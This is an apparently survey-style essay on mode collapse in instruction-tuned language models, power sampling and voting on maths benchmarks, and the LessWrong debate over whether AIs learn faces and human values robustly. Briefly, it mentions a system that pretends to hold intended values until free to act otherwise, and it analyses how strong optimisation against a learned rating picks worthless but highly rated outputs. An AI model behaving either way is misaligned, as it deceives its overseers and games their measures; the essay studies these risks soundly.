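The success of verbalized sampling suggests that tuned models retain information about the range of possible answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this directly in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o, at temperature 1, to draw one outcome from a distribution specified in the prompt, and repeated each request 200 times.

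| Request | Most frequent answer | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| A with probability 70%, B with 30% | A | 100% |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | The first | 98% |
| 1 or 5 with equal probability, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 | 100% |
| A random integer from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% |
| A random integer from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% |
| A coin flip | Heads | 85% |

GPT-4o nearly always returned the most probable option when the requested probabilities were unequal. When Jang and colleagues swapped the probabilities of A and B, the answer switched from A to B, so the model was using the instruction. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

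*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar bias in models that take both pictures and text. Most of them favoured option C in a task where every option should have been equally likely.

A higher temperature would not solve the problem. On some of the tasks, GPT-4o's top answer was over a million times as probable as the runner-up, a gap of more than 14 nats in log-probability. Restoring a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

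Jang and colleagues measured errors by total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

where p is the requested distribution and q the observed one. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have no outcome in common. A model that always answers A when it should do so 70% of the time has a distance of 0.3. Over five tasks, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.52. Seven other prompts, including one that guided it through a sampling algorithm step by step, left it between 0.43 and 0.52. When the prompt asked for the whole distribution in a single answer, the distance fell to 0.03.

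A model can describe a distribution given in the prompt by doing little more than copying it. Opinion surveys are a harder test because the model has to know how people answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and asked GPT-4o to answer each one as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The combined answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real results, compared with 0.22 when they asked the model once for the overall distribution, with no imaginary people. When they repeated a question 50 times for the same imaginary person, the answer never changed for 57% of the combinations of question and person.

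A real person might also give the same answer 50 times, but a description with six traits fits many people who disagree with each other. Using the traits of actual respondents did not reduce the distance (0.48). Jang and colleagues then reduced it to 0.36 by varying the order of the options, the wording and the position of the description in the prompt.

### Which stage of tuning narrows the model

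Jang and colleagues also compared base models with their tuned versions on a similar set of five tasks.

| Model | Base: average distance | Tuned: average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models also failed, on two of the five tasks. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised, without RLHF, and text-davinci-002 was tuned the same way, so preference training cannot be the only cause of the narrowing.

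OLMo-2 is an open model whose developers released a version from every stage of its training. Its distance was 0.24 as a base model and 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning. It rose to 0.41 after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and to 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A version of Qwen2.5 that had received trillions more tokens of ordinary training, much of it on code, did no worse than the base model. Jang and colleagues therefore attribute the increase to instruction tuning, not to further training in general. Each OLMo-2 stage builds on the last, so the figures do not show how much each would narrow a model by itself.

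The typicality bias could contribute at the preference stages, but the increase after supervised fine-tuning needs another explanation. Someone who writes an example answer to "pick a random number" has to write one number, and the model learns from that answer without seeing the alternatives. Rewards have a similar effect because they usually score each answer separately, and as Jang and colleagues note, a model then earns the most reward by repeating the single best answer.

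Evidence conflicts on whether supervised fine-tuning reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites Liu's finding that it preserved variety while DPO reduced it. After tuning, all of a model's answers had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Both results may be right, because variety of meaning in answers to factual questions differs from drawing outcomes with given probabilities. The TruthfulQA figures are also weak evidence of harm, because answers to a question with one correct answer should all mean the same thing.

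The content of the tuning data also matters. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) counted how many of 193 survey questions got only one answer from a model. A model prompted to imitate a social group gave only one answer on 6 to 17 questions, depending on the group. OpinionGPT, which has a separate tuned module for each group, did so on 0 to 7.

### Samples that shift towards an ideal

According to Zhang and colleagues, a tuned model gives the most probable of the good answers. Its answer might instead be the average or an ideal. Barsalou found that both affect how people judge the best example of a category. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility, mainly on GPT-4, using experiments that Adam Bear, Joshua Knobe and others had designed for people.

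Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" so that the model would have no prior information about it. The prompt listed the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 45 and standard deviation 10. In one version, they described glubbing as healthy, said that more was better, and gave each number a grade that rose with the hours. In another, they described it as harmful, and the grades fell as the hours rose. A neutral version had no grades. They then asked the model for the first number of hours that came to mind, running each version 100 times, and asked for the average in separate runs.

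GPT-4 reported the average accurately in all three versions. The numbers that "came to mind" averaged 46.7 when glubbing was good and 36.5 when it was bad. When glubbing was neutral, these numbers did not differ reliably from the reported averages, and random grades caused no shift. The pattern was similar when the hours formed two clusters, around 35 and 65, instead of one.

The harmful version shifted the answers by 8.5 hours, or 0.85 standard deviations, while the healthy version shifted them by only 1.7 hours. The prompt also indicated which direction was better, which may have steered GPT-4's answers. Still, the result shows that the answer can depend on both the distribution and the ideal in the prompt, even when the model can give the average correctly.

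In a second experiment, Sivaprasad and colleagues took 36 real quantities, such as hours of television a day or lies a week, and asked for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind. For 24 of them, the first number lay on the ideal side of the average, which would be unlikely by chance.

GPT-4 gave nearly the same number in most categories. Its answers averaged 3.7 for the calories a person consumes in a day, 3.35 for the percentage of students who cheat in an exam and 3.2 for hours of sleep. In 28 of the 36 categories, the sample was between 2 and 5. Most of the averages were above 3 and most of the ideals were lower than the averages, so a model that answered 3 every time would have been on the same side of the average as the ideal in 26 categories. The experiment is better evidence of mode collapse than of a pull towards ideals.

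In an earlier study, people's answers to these questions did follow the category, averaging 1,859 for calories and 7.3 for hours of sleep. Their answers fell on the ideal side of the average in 29 of 40 categories, but the size of the shift in people was almost uncorrelated with its size in GPT-4 (−0.02). GPT-4 also gave stricter ideals, with zero as the ideal in 19 categories, compared with only one for people. People put the ideal percentage of high-school students who drink at 13.7%.

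The third experiment is the closest to a request for the best example of a category. GPT-4 rated 48 descriptions, six for each of eight categories, on how average, how ideal and how prototypical they were. One described a high-school teacher who knows the material but is boring to listen to. The prototypicality ratings fell on the ideal side of the average ratings for 39 of 46 descriptions. For cars, the mean ratings were 2.6 for average, 4.1 for ideal and 4.1 for prototypical. This time the correlation between GPT-4's shifts and people's was 0.33, and the two shifted in opposite directions for only two categories.

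The prototypicality score combines ratings of how "good", "paradigmatic" and "prototypical" an example each description is. The word "good" may lead raters to judge quality, though the three ratings agreed closely. In the published version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), Sivaprasad and colleagues add that prompts designed to remove the bias removed only part of it.

These experiments suggest that a model could learn about ideals from ordinary text, but they do not show that tuning causes the shift, because GPT-4 is tuned and Sivaprasad and colleagues did not test its base version. The formula from Zhang and colleagues shows how preference training could also produce a shift. It multiplies a sharpened base distribution by a factor that grows with usefulness. If the base distribution is a Gaussian with mean 45 and standard deviation 10, and r_true/β rises by 0.05 for every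 extra hour, the mean moves to 50 when there is no typicality bias (γ = 1). With γ = 6, the mean moves only to 45.8, and the standard deviation falls to 4.1. Under this formula, a stronger preference for familiar text keeps answers closer to the base model's mode, while a stronger preference for good answers moves them towards the ideal.

### Whether narrowing helps users

Someone who asks a question once usually wants the best answer rather than a random sample. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to a claim being true. If it samples faithfully, it outputs "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, so a user who sees one answer cannot tell how confident the model is. A tuned model that always outputs "probably" has no variety but gives the user more information. Lowering a base model's temperature also narrows its answers, but it can cause repetitive loops.

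Narrowed outputs are a disadvantage when people need more than one answer. Many users who ask for a story get the same character names, such as Elara or Elias. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists further disadvantages in creative writing, mathematical proofs and automated research, where a second attempt helps only if it differs from the first. *PRISM* (2026) argues that in reinforcement learning, a model that repeats one solution stops improving because it receives feedback only on variants of that solution.

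Narrowing also hides how likely the other answers were. If a model always answers A, a user cannot tell from its answers whether A has a probability of 51% or 99%, however often they ask. A pollster or a social scientist who simulates a population needs that information. Asking the model for the distribution can recover some of it, but does not help a simulation in which each imaginary person has to act separately.

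Jang and colleagues propose that developers score groups of answers together and reward a model for matching a distribution when the instruction specifies one. A model trained this way could still give a single best answer to a factual question and vary its answers when asked repeatedly for a random number. They have not tested the proposal.

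## Sharpened sampling for reasoning problems, 2022 to 2026

Narrow outputs are less of a drawback for mathematics problems than for stories, because most mathematics problems have a single right answer. From 2022, researchers raised scores on tests of mathematics, science and programming by favouring outputs to which a model already assigns high probability, without training it further. In other tasks, searching for high-probability outputs has produced empty translations and repetitive loops. Whether these results really conflict depends on whether the probability is that of a final answer or a whole text, and on how thoroughly the program searches.

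### Voting over final answers

A language model that works through a problem step by step can reach the same answer in many ways. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, which samples several worked solutions, reads the final answer from each and returns the most frequent one. As Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, write the rule, it returns

argmax_a Σ 1{A(x_i) = a}, summed over the sampled solutions x_i

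where A(x) is the final answer of solution x and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The probability of an answer is the total probability of all the texts that end in it. With enough samples, the most frequent answer is very likely the most probable one, so voting estimates the mode of the answers rather than the mode of the texts. In the first section's example about the capital of Australia, a vote would return Canberra, although "Sydney." was the most probable string. Voting is minimum Bayes risk decoding with a similarity measure that compares only final answers.

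Voting makes a model's most probable answer even more likely to be chosen. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of nine samples is correct 73% of the time, but if the model is correct only 40% of the time, the majority is correct 27% of the time.

### Raising whole texts to a power

Later work sharpened the distribution over texts instead. The power distribution raises the probability of each whole text to a power a and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

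p_a(x) = p(x)^a / Σ p(x')^a, summed over all texts x'

At a = 1 the sharpened distribution is the model's own, and as a grows it concentrates on the mode. The typicality bias would produce the same distribution among equally useful answers, with γ in place of a.

Sampling at a temperature of 1/a raises the probability of each token to the power a separately, not the probability of the whole text. In the first section's example, token A has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten endings of 0.1 each. Token B has a probability of 0.4 and leads to one ending of 0.9 and another of 0.1. When whole-text probabilities are raised to the power a = 4, the texts that start with A have a total weight of 10 × 0.06⁴, or 0.00013, and those that start with B have 0.36⁴ + 0.04⁴, or 0.0168.

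| Distribution | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 1/4 | 84% | 16% |
| Power distribution, a = 4 | 0.8% | 99.2% |

Temperature sampling sums the probabilities of each token's endings and then raises the sum to the power a, which gives 0.6⁴ against 0.4⁴. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete text to the power a before summing, so it favours a token that leads to a few very probable texts over one that leads to many less probable ones. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows that, under the power distribution, a token with a single possible ending outweighs a token of probability q with N equally likely endings exactly when the first token's probability is above q / N^(1−1/a). For A's values of q and N, the threshold is 0.11.

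### Metropolis-Hastings step by step

Nobody can add up p(x')^a over all possible texts, so a program cannot draw from the power distribution directly. Karan and Du used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which dates from 1953 and needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two texts. The sum cancels out of the ratio. With a = 4, their program works as follows:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/4.
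2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far.
3. Keep everything before that position and rewrite the rest, up to the end of the current block, at temperature 1/4.
4. Compare the new text x' with the old text x, and accept x' with probability min(1, R), where R = [p(x') / p(x)]^a × q(x) / q(x'). Here q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that ending. If the program rejects x', it keeps x.
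5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then write the next block and go on, up to 3,072 tokens.

The factor q(x) / q(x') corrects for endings that the rewriting step produces too often. In the example with A and B, suppose the current text starts with A and the program proposes the text that starts with B and has probability 0.36. The first factor of R is (0.36 / 0.06)⁴, or 1,296, and the second is 0.0835 / 0.165, or about 0.51. R is about 656, so the program always accepts the proposal. It accepts the reverse move only about once in 656 proposals. When it rewrites from the first token, it proposes A about five times as often as B, but it still spends 99.2% of its time on texts that start with B, as the power distribution requires.

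That guarantee holds only after enough steps, and real texts have far more alternatives than two-token texts. The method also generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a typical solution of 679 tokens.

### Scores against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared the method with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards a model for answers that a program marks correct. They trained the GRPO versions on part of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and tested all versions on three benchmarks with one response per problem. MATH500 contains 500 other problems from MATH, HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, and GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 best questions in GPQA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

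| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Temperature 1/4 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Temperature 1/4 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
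| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Temperature 1/4 | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval, which the GRPO training had not targeted. The comparison is less informative for Phi, which Microsoft had already tuned. GRPO was a weak baseline there because it barely changed Phi's MATH500 score and lowered its HumanEval score.

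The lower temperature alone produced most of the gain on MATH500, 19 of the 25 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 13 of the 21 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Karan and Du also measured how probable each solution was under the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO's solutions clustered at the highest probabilities, with those from power sampling close behind. This fits the view that reinforcement learning largely sharpens a base model's distribution. But power sampling produced more varied solutions than GRPO. When they counted a problem as solved if at least one of several attempts was right, power sampling beat GRPO on MATH500 and matched the base model when there were many attempts.

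### Whether the samplers reach the power distribution

If the first few sentences of a solution commit it to a bad approach, the sampler has to rewrite from near the start to change it. Random positions rarely fall that early. If the choice comes at token 20 of a 600-token solution, only one rewrite in 30 starts early enough. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) therefore choose positions where the entropy of the next token has just jumped, a sign that the model could continue in several ways. On MATH500, 63% of the final answers were distinct when they rewrote repeatedly from positions with large jumps, compared with 47% from positions with small ones.

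Zhou and colleagues ran Karan and Du's original sampler and their own on five models, averaging most scores over eight runs. The original sampler beat sampling at temperature 1/4 by 2.2 to 5.1 points on MATH500, but on GPQA Diamond it was ahead for only one of the five models. Karan and Du's gain on GPQA Diamond may therefore have been partly luck, since a single run over its 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. Zhou and colleagues' sampler raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 73.1% to 79.0%.

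A programming shortcut also kept the original sampler from reaching its target, the power distribution. When a rewritten text ended early, later rewrites went only as far as its new end, so the text could become shorter but never longer. In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that such a sampler can stay a fixed distance from the power distribution however long it runs. Their method lets every rewrite run to the full length. It also runs several copies of the sampler at different powers. Neighbouring copies can swap texts, and always do so when the copy with the lower power holds the more probable text.

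With Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, their method scored 88.0% on MATH500, compared with 83.9% for ordinary sampling and 82.2% for Karan and Du's sampler. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the original sampler scored below ordinary sampling on most tests.

### Faithful sharpening and short answers

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether the power distribution is worth reaching. They show that existing samplers do not reach it with realistic amounts of compute. At high powers, the Metropolis-Hastings sampler accepted almost no rewrites except those that raised the text's probability, and then got stuck. They also examined Power-SMC, a faster method that writes many texts in parallel and periodically drops some and copies others. By the end, its 64 texts had only six distinct beginnings.

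To test the power distribution itself as a target, Talwar and colleagues trained models to follow it. They used the objective from the previous section, whose optimal distribution multiplies each text's base probability by exp(r/β). If the reward r is β(a − 1) log p(x), the product is p(x)^a, which gives the power distribution. The reward is computed without checking whether an answer is right.

The baseline was best-of-N, which draws N texts at temperature 1/4 and keeps the one with the highest probability, either in total or on average per token. A variant keeps the four most probable of 16 partial texts after every 64 tokens and copies them, much like a beam search with random choices. Scores are percentages at a = 4.

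| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B: GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct: MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct: GPQA | Phi-3.5: MATH500 | Phi-3.5: GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, average | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
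| Best-of-N, total | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
| Best-of-N, repeated selection | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
| Trained on the power distribution | failed | failed | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

Training failed for the base model because its answers became far too short. Short texts have the same advantage as the empty translations, and a high power multiplies it. Suppose 2^60 equally likely worked solutions share nearly all of a model's probability, and a bare guess has a probability of 2^−20, about one in a million. At a = 4, the solutions have a total weight of 2^60 × 2^−240, or 2^−180, while the guess has a weight of 2^−80. A sample from the power distribution is therefore almost always the guess, and this holds for any power well above 1.5.

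Imperfect search hides the bias toward short answers here, as it did in translation. Karan and Du's sampler produced solutions averaging 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model. This fits Talwar and colleagues' view that the samplers avoid short answers only because they never reach the power distribution.

Talwar and colleagues' scores support a weaker claim than their conclusion that best-of-N matches or exceeds sharpening. On MATH500, plain best-of-N trailed Power-SMC by 3.4 points for the base model and 2.8 for Phi, and only the variant with repeated selection came close. On GPQA, the trained Instruct model beat every form of best-of-N by at least 4.5 points, though training brought no gain for Phi. Zhou and colleagues' sampler beat best-of-N in eleven of twelve comparisons using about the same number of tokens.

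The extra gain on mathematics over low-temperature sampling is real, but the evidence does not show that it comes from sampling the power distribution correctly. Zhou and colleagues' sampler also found texts with higher probability than the original sampler did, so a better search for probable texts would explain its scores equally well.

### More correct solutions, worse votes

Yang and colleagues found that power sampling and voting often do not work well together, although each improves on a single sample. In a made-up problem, three correct solutions have a probability of 0.1 each, one wrong solution has 0.15, and the remaining 0.55 is spread evenly over 55 solutions with other wrong answers. The correct answer has 30% of the probability and wins the vote. Power sampling at a = 4 raises its share to 37%, but the strongest wrong answer rises from 15% to 63% and wins instead.

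The chance that at least one of eight samples is correct also rises, from 94% to 98%, so scores would improve on a test that counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds.

Yang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each problem from three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They compared an ordinary vote with one that weighted each solution by p(x)³. The exponent is 3 because a = 4 requires four factors of p(x), and sampling already accounts for one. The table shows the percentage correct on LiveAoPSBench (olympiad-level mathematics) and PHYSICS (university physics).

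| Test and model | One sample | Ordinary vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveAoPSBench, Nemotron 4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Qwen3.5 9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Ministral 8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 |
| PHYSICS, Nemotron 4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 |
| PHYSICS, Qwen3.5 9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 |
| PHYSICS, Ministral 8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 |

On a programming benchmark, where a measure of similarity between whole programs replaced the vote, weighting helped two of the three models. In one setting that Yang and colleagues examined closely, weighting raised the average probability of the correct answer from 43% to 46%, but the correct answer went from leading the strongest wrong answer by an average of 13 points to trailing it by 7.

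The experiment reweights ordinary samples instead of drawing new ones from the power distribution. If one solution has a log-probability 5 nats higher than another, its weight is e^15, or about 3 million, times as large. With such weights, the vote usually returns the answer of the most probable solution, so the experiment comes close to comparing majority voting with best-of-8. Yang and colleagues found that weighting rarely changed the result on 1,118 questions, but they weighted texts that Power-SMC had already produced.

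Voting can still help when the samplers themselves produce the texts. Theodoropoulos and colleagues took the majority answer across copies running at different powers, and this answer beat the single chosen text in 11 of 12 comparisons. With Qwen3-8B, voting raised the score on AIME problems from 78.3% to 81.7%.

Yang and colleagues propose replacing each solution's probability with its rank among the eight, so that no solution can dominate by a huge margin. This method improved on the ordinary vote in five of nine settings, by at most 1.5 points, and its largest loss was 1.0 point.

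### When probability tracks correctness

High-probability answers tend to be correct when errors come from improbable slips. If each token of a 600-token solution has a one in a thousand chance of a fatal mistake, 45% of samples contain at least one. At temperature 1/4, these mistakes almost disappear. This would explain why a low temperature added 24 points to Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score but only 2 to that of its instruction-tuned version, whose distribution was already narrower. Low temperatures can, however, make reasoning models get stuck in loops.

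*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern across MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA combined. Wrong answers tended to have higher total entropy than right ones, meaning the model was less certain while writing them. Total entropy also grows with length, so part of the difference may come from wrong answers being longer.

Length matters most when the program compares whole texts. For the Qwen2.5-7B base model, choosing the text with the highest average probability per token raised the MATH500 score by 4 points compared with low-temperature sampling, while choosing by total probability lowered it slightly. Instruction tuning reduces the bias toward short texts because tuned models seldom stop after a few words. The task also matters because different solutions can support each other by reaching the same short answer, which isn't possible for an open-ended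 request.

A model's probabilities are of little help when it has hardly any information about the answer. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 29% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%, whether it used ordinary sampling, a low temperature or the original power sampler. When the model's most probable answer is wrong, its probabilities are misleading, and adding more votes only reinforces the error.

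## What a mode can show about a learned concept, 2022 to 2026

A program can't check judgments about human values the way it can check the answer to a mathematics problem, because nobody has an answer key for values. In 2022, a debate about whether machines could learn human values depended partly on what a face generator's most face-like picture would look like.

### Grace's argument from faces

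Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. People value many things, and he held that a future shaped by a system missing even one of those values could be worthless. If the system had learned everything except that people get bored, it might replay a single perfect experience forever.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that one could call human faces fragile for the same reason, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) But systems that learn faces from examples do not omit the nose. She pointed to the website This Person Does Not Exist, which shows faces made by a StyleGAN, and printed eight unselected examples. Almost none of the site's faces had an obviously wrong shape, though she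 had once seen one made of neon green goo. In her view, learning from many examples produces smaller errors than working from memory, as when a child drawing a face forgets the nose or a person writing down human values forgets boredom.

Grace also argued that small errors may not matter. People's values already differ, so human values cover a region, and a future controlled by an AI with values inside that region would be no worse than one controlled by some other person. She could not think of any values close enough to human ones that a trained AI could end up with them, yet still disastrous. She did name one way training could go badly wrong, in which a system pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on different ones.

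Grace's evidence about faces consists of samples, and eight samples are too few to show that failures are rare. A generator that failed on 31% of its pictures would still make eight good ones in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million good pictures in a row. Grace had evidently seen more than eight faces on the site. But if the site truncates, as researchers usually do when they display faces, all of them came from a distribution less prone to failures than the one the network learned.

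### The "faciest possible" image

Ronny Fernandez, who thought the section on values was the strongest part of Grace's essay, asked several people on Twitter what they made of the essay. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that AIs can figure out what a face is, but said that if you ask them for the "faciest possible thing", it does not look much like a human face. He called this one of many objections.

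A commenter on the forum LessWrong called the request confused. The commenter wrote that a machine learning researcher would take it to mean the face at the point of highest density in the latent space, which one finds by setting the generator's Gaussian random numbers to zero. The result is a normal face, and the commenter posted the one from StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of StyleGAN. The commenter thought Soares probably meant the image that a classifier or a GAN's discriminator scores highest, but said nobody uses a face generator that way.

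Another participant defended Soares's reading, arguing that someone who wants a really good essay wants the one their standard of quality ranks highest, not the most probable one. The participant added that the most probable essay would be a single word, or one word repeated if the ranking corrected for length. The single-word claim fits the empty outputs that exact search finds. The repeated-word claim may fit essays, but it does not fit translation, where exact search with length normalization came close to beam search in quality.

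### Zero input, highest density and highest score

The zero-input face is ordinary, but this shows less than the commenter thought. StyleGAN rescales every list of random numbers to the same length before the mapping network receives it, so only the list's direction matters. All directions are equally likely, and a list of zeros has no direction. Zero is therefore an input the mapping network never received in training, not its most probable input. The ordinary face is better evidence that the network behaves smoothly near the centre, as the average face had already suggested.

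The commenter made the same claim about diffusion models without showing a picture, but the claim is doubtful for these models. Many diffusion samplers draw new random numbers at every step. Setting all of them to zero gives the high-density sampler of Karczewski and colleagues, which produced blank pictures when sampling switched to it at a high noise level.

The image with the highest density over pixels is usually not the face a model generates from an all-zero input, though the two are the same in special cases such as Glow's face model. A GAN gives no density, so the commenter could not say how probable the posted face was. In diffusion models, the highest-density images that anyone has found are blank, cartoon-like or blurred, but none is known to be the mode.

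*Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that people can make pictures that look ordinary to them but that a network classifies quite differently. The picture a classifier scores highest would therefore probably look strange.

The three differ in the one-number example from the first section. A face is represented by its size x = e^z, where z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Other objects have sizes generated the same way, except that z has mean −2. Zero input gives a face of size 1. The density of faces peaks at 0.37. If faces and other objects are equally common, an object of that size is equally likely to be either. No size indicates a face most clearly, because the probability that an object is a face keeps rising towards 100% as its size grows.

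A person's own sense of what is face-like may have the same problem. One participant expected that a picture tuned to excite someone's face-detecting brain circuits as strongly as possible would look monstrous. Another suggested that cartoon faces with exaggerated features may already be close to such a picture, yet they do not look monstrous. Research on caricatures suggests that the strongest response and the best example can differ, since the drawings people recognised fastest were not the ones they chose as the best likeness.

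### From the mode to the concept

A strange mode is only weak evidence that a model learned a concept badly. Soares did not draw that conclusion, since he granted that AIs can learn what a face is. A model that has learned its data perfectly can still have a strange mode when the probability is spread over many good outputs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90% of badly trained models and 80% of well-trained ones have strange modes. If the two kinds are equally common, seeing a strange mode raises the probability of bad training from 50% to only 53%.

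A bad mode is stronger evidence of an error when few outputs are acceptable, because a bad output must then have a large share of the probability to be the mode. In such cases, a bad mode shows that the model, or its training data, is wrong about that question.

An ordinary mode is no better evidence that a model learned the concept well. Suppose a model gives one excellent portrait a probability of 0.001 and spreads the remaining probability evenly over a trillion pictures of static. The portrait is the mode, about a billion times as probable as any other picture, but about 999 in every 1,000 samples are static.

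StyleGAN is a milder real case, though it involves the average face rather than the mode. The average face is clean, and seeing it alone would not show that some of the generator's untruncated faces are faulty or that the generator misses part of the variety in the photographs.

### Better evidence than the mode

Samples from the whole distribution are much more informative than the mode, provided one also checks what they leave out. Inspecting faces one by one reveals malformed ones, but not the kinds of faces the model fails to generate. In experiments by Miller and colleagues, people judged StyleGAN2's faces to be human more often than real faces. Measures that compare whole sets of pictures, such as precision and recall, can detect missing variety.

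A mode can also be informative once degenerate outputs are excluded, as Yoshida and colleagues did by conditioning on a learned measure of quality. If the mode is still bad after such conditioning, empty strings and loops can't explain it, so either the model learned the task badly or the measure of quality is wrong. A good mode is weaker evidence about what the model learned, because the measure selects for quality regardless.

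Researchers can also ask people for the average, the ideal and the best example of a category, and compare their answers with the model's. Sivaprasad and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and found specific failures that a picture of a mode could not have shown, such as an answer of about 3.7 for a person's daily calories.

Anyone making such a comparison has to state whose judgement and which standard they are using, because the studies of trees and birds found that the best example of a category varies with both. Soares and the commenters never said which standard "most face-like" should meet. For human values, the ideal seems more relevant than the average, since people's usual behavior often differs from what they think is best. People may also disagree most about ideals.

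A system may learn a concept accurately and still not act on it. Several participants in the LessWrong thread insisted that an advanced AI would of course understand human values, and that the difficulty had always been making it care about them. Others quoted a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky described the real problem as communicating what "good" covers when no training data can fully define it. Grace's comparison doesn't address whether a system acts on what it has learned, because a face generator's only task is to make faces. A planner could have a good model of human values and use it only to predict what people will do.

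### Systems that pick their top-rated option

Grace's face generator draws samples, so errors that are rare in its distribution are rare in use. A planner might instead rate many plans with a learned model of human values and carry out the one rated highest. Best-of-N sampling already works this way on a small scale, usually rating outputs with a reward model, though Talwar and colleagues used probability.

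The effect depends on the kind of error in the ratings. In one made-up case, the true values of the options and the errors in their ratings are both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. In another, the ratings are perfect except that one option in a million is worthless but rated above every good one.

| Options considered | Gaussian errors: average true value of the top-rated option | Rare errors: chance that the top-rated option is worthless |
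|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 3.4 | 63% |
| 100 million | 4.0 | practically 100% |

When rating errors are Gaussian, more search always helps, although the option it finds is only half as good as its rating. When errors are rare but large, more search makes failure nearly certain, even though someone drawing single options at random would find only one error in a million.

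Conditioning lies between sampling and picking. One participant in the thread argued that the way to get a good essay is to sample from the essays that are good, which is how guided diffusion models combine a model of typical outputs with a judge of quality. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | rated good) = p(x) × p(rated good | x) / p(rated good)

so if 1% of essays get a good rating, conditioning multiplies the probability of any essay by at most 100. An essay that is worthless but certain to get a good rating, and that the model would write once in a trillion samples, then turns up at most once in ten billion.

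Stronger selection removes this protection. The optimal distribution in RLHF multiplies each output's base probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty for leaving the base model. Suppose a worthless output has a base probability of one in a trillion and a reward 5 points above all the others. At β = 1, its probability is still below one in a billion. Below about β = 0.18, it has most of the probability.

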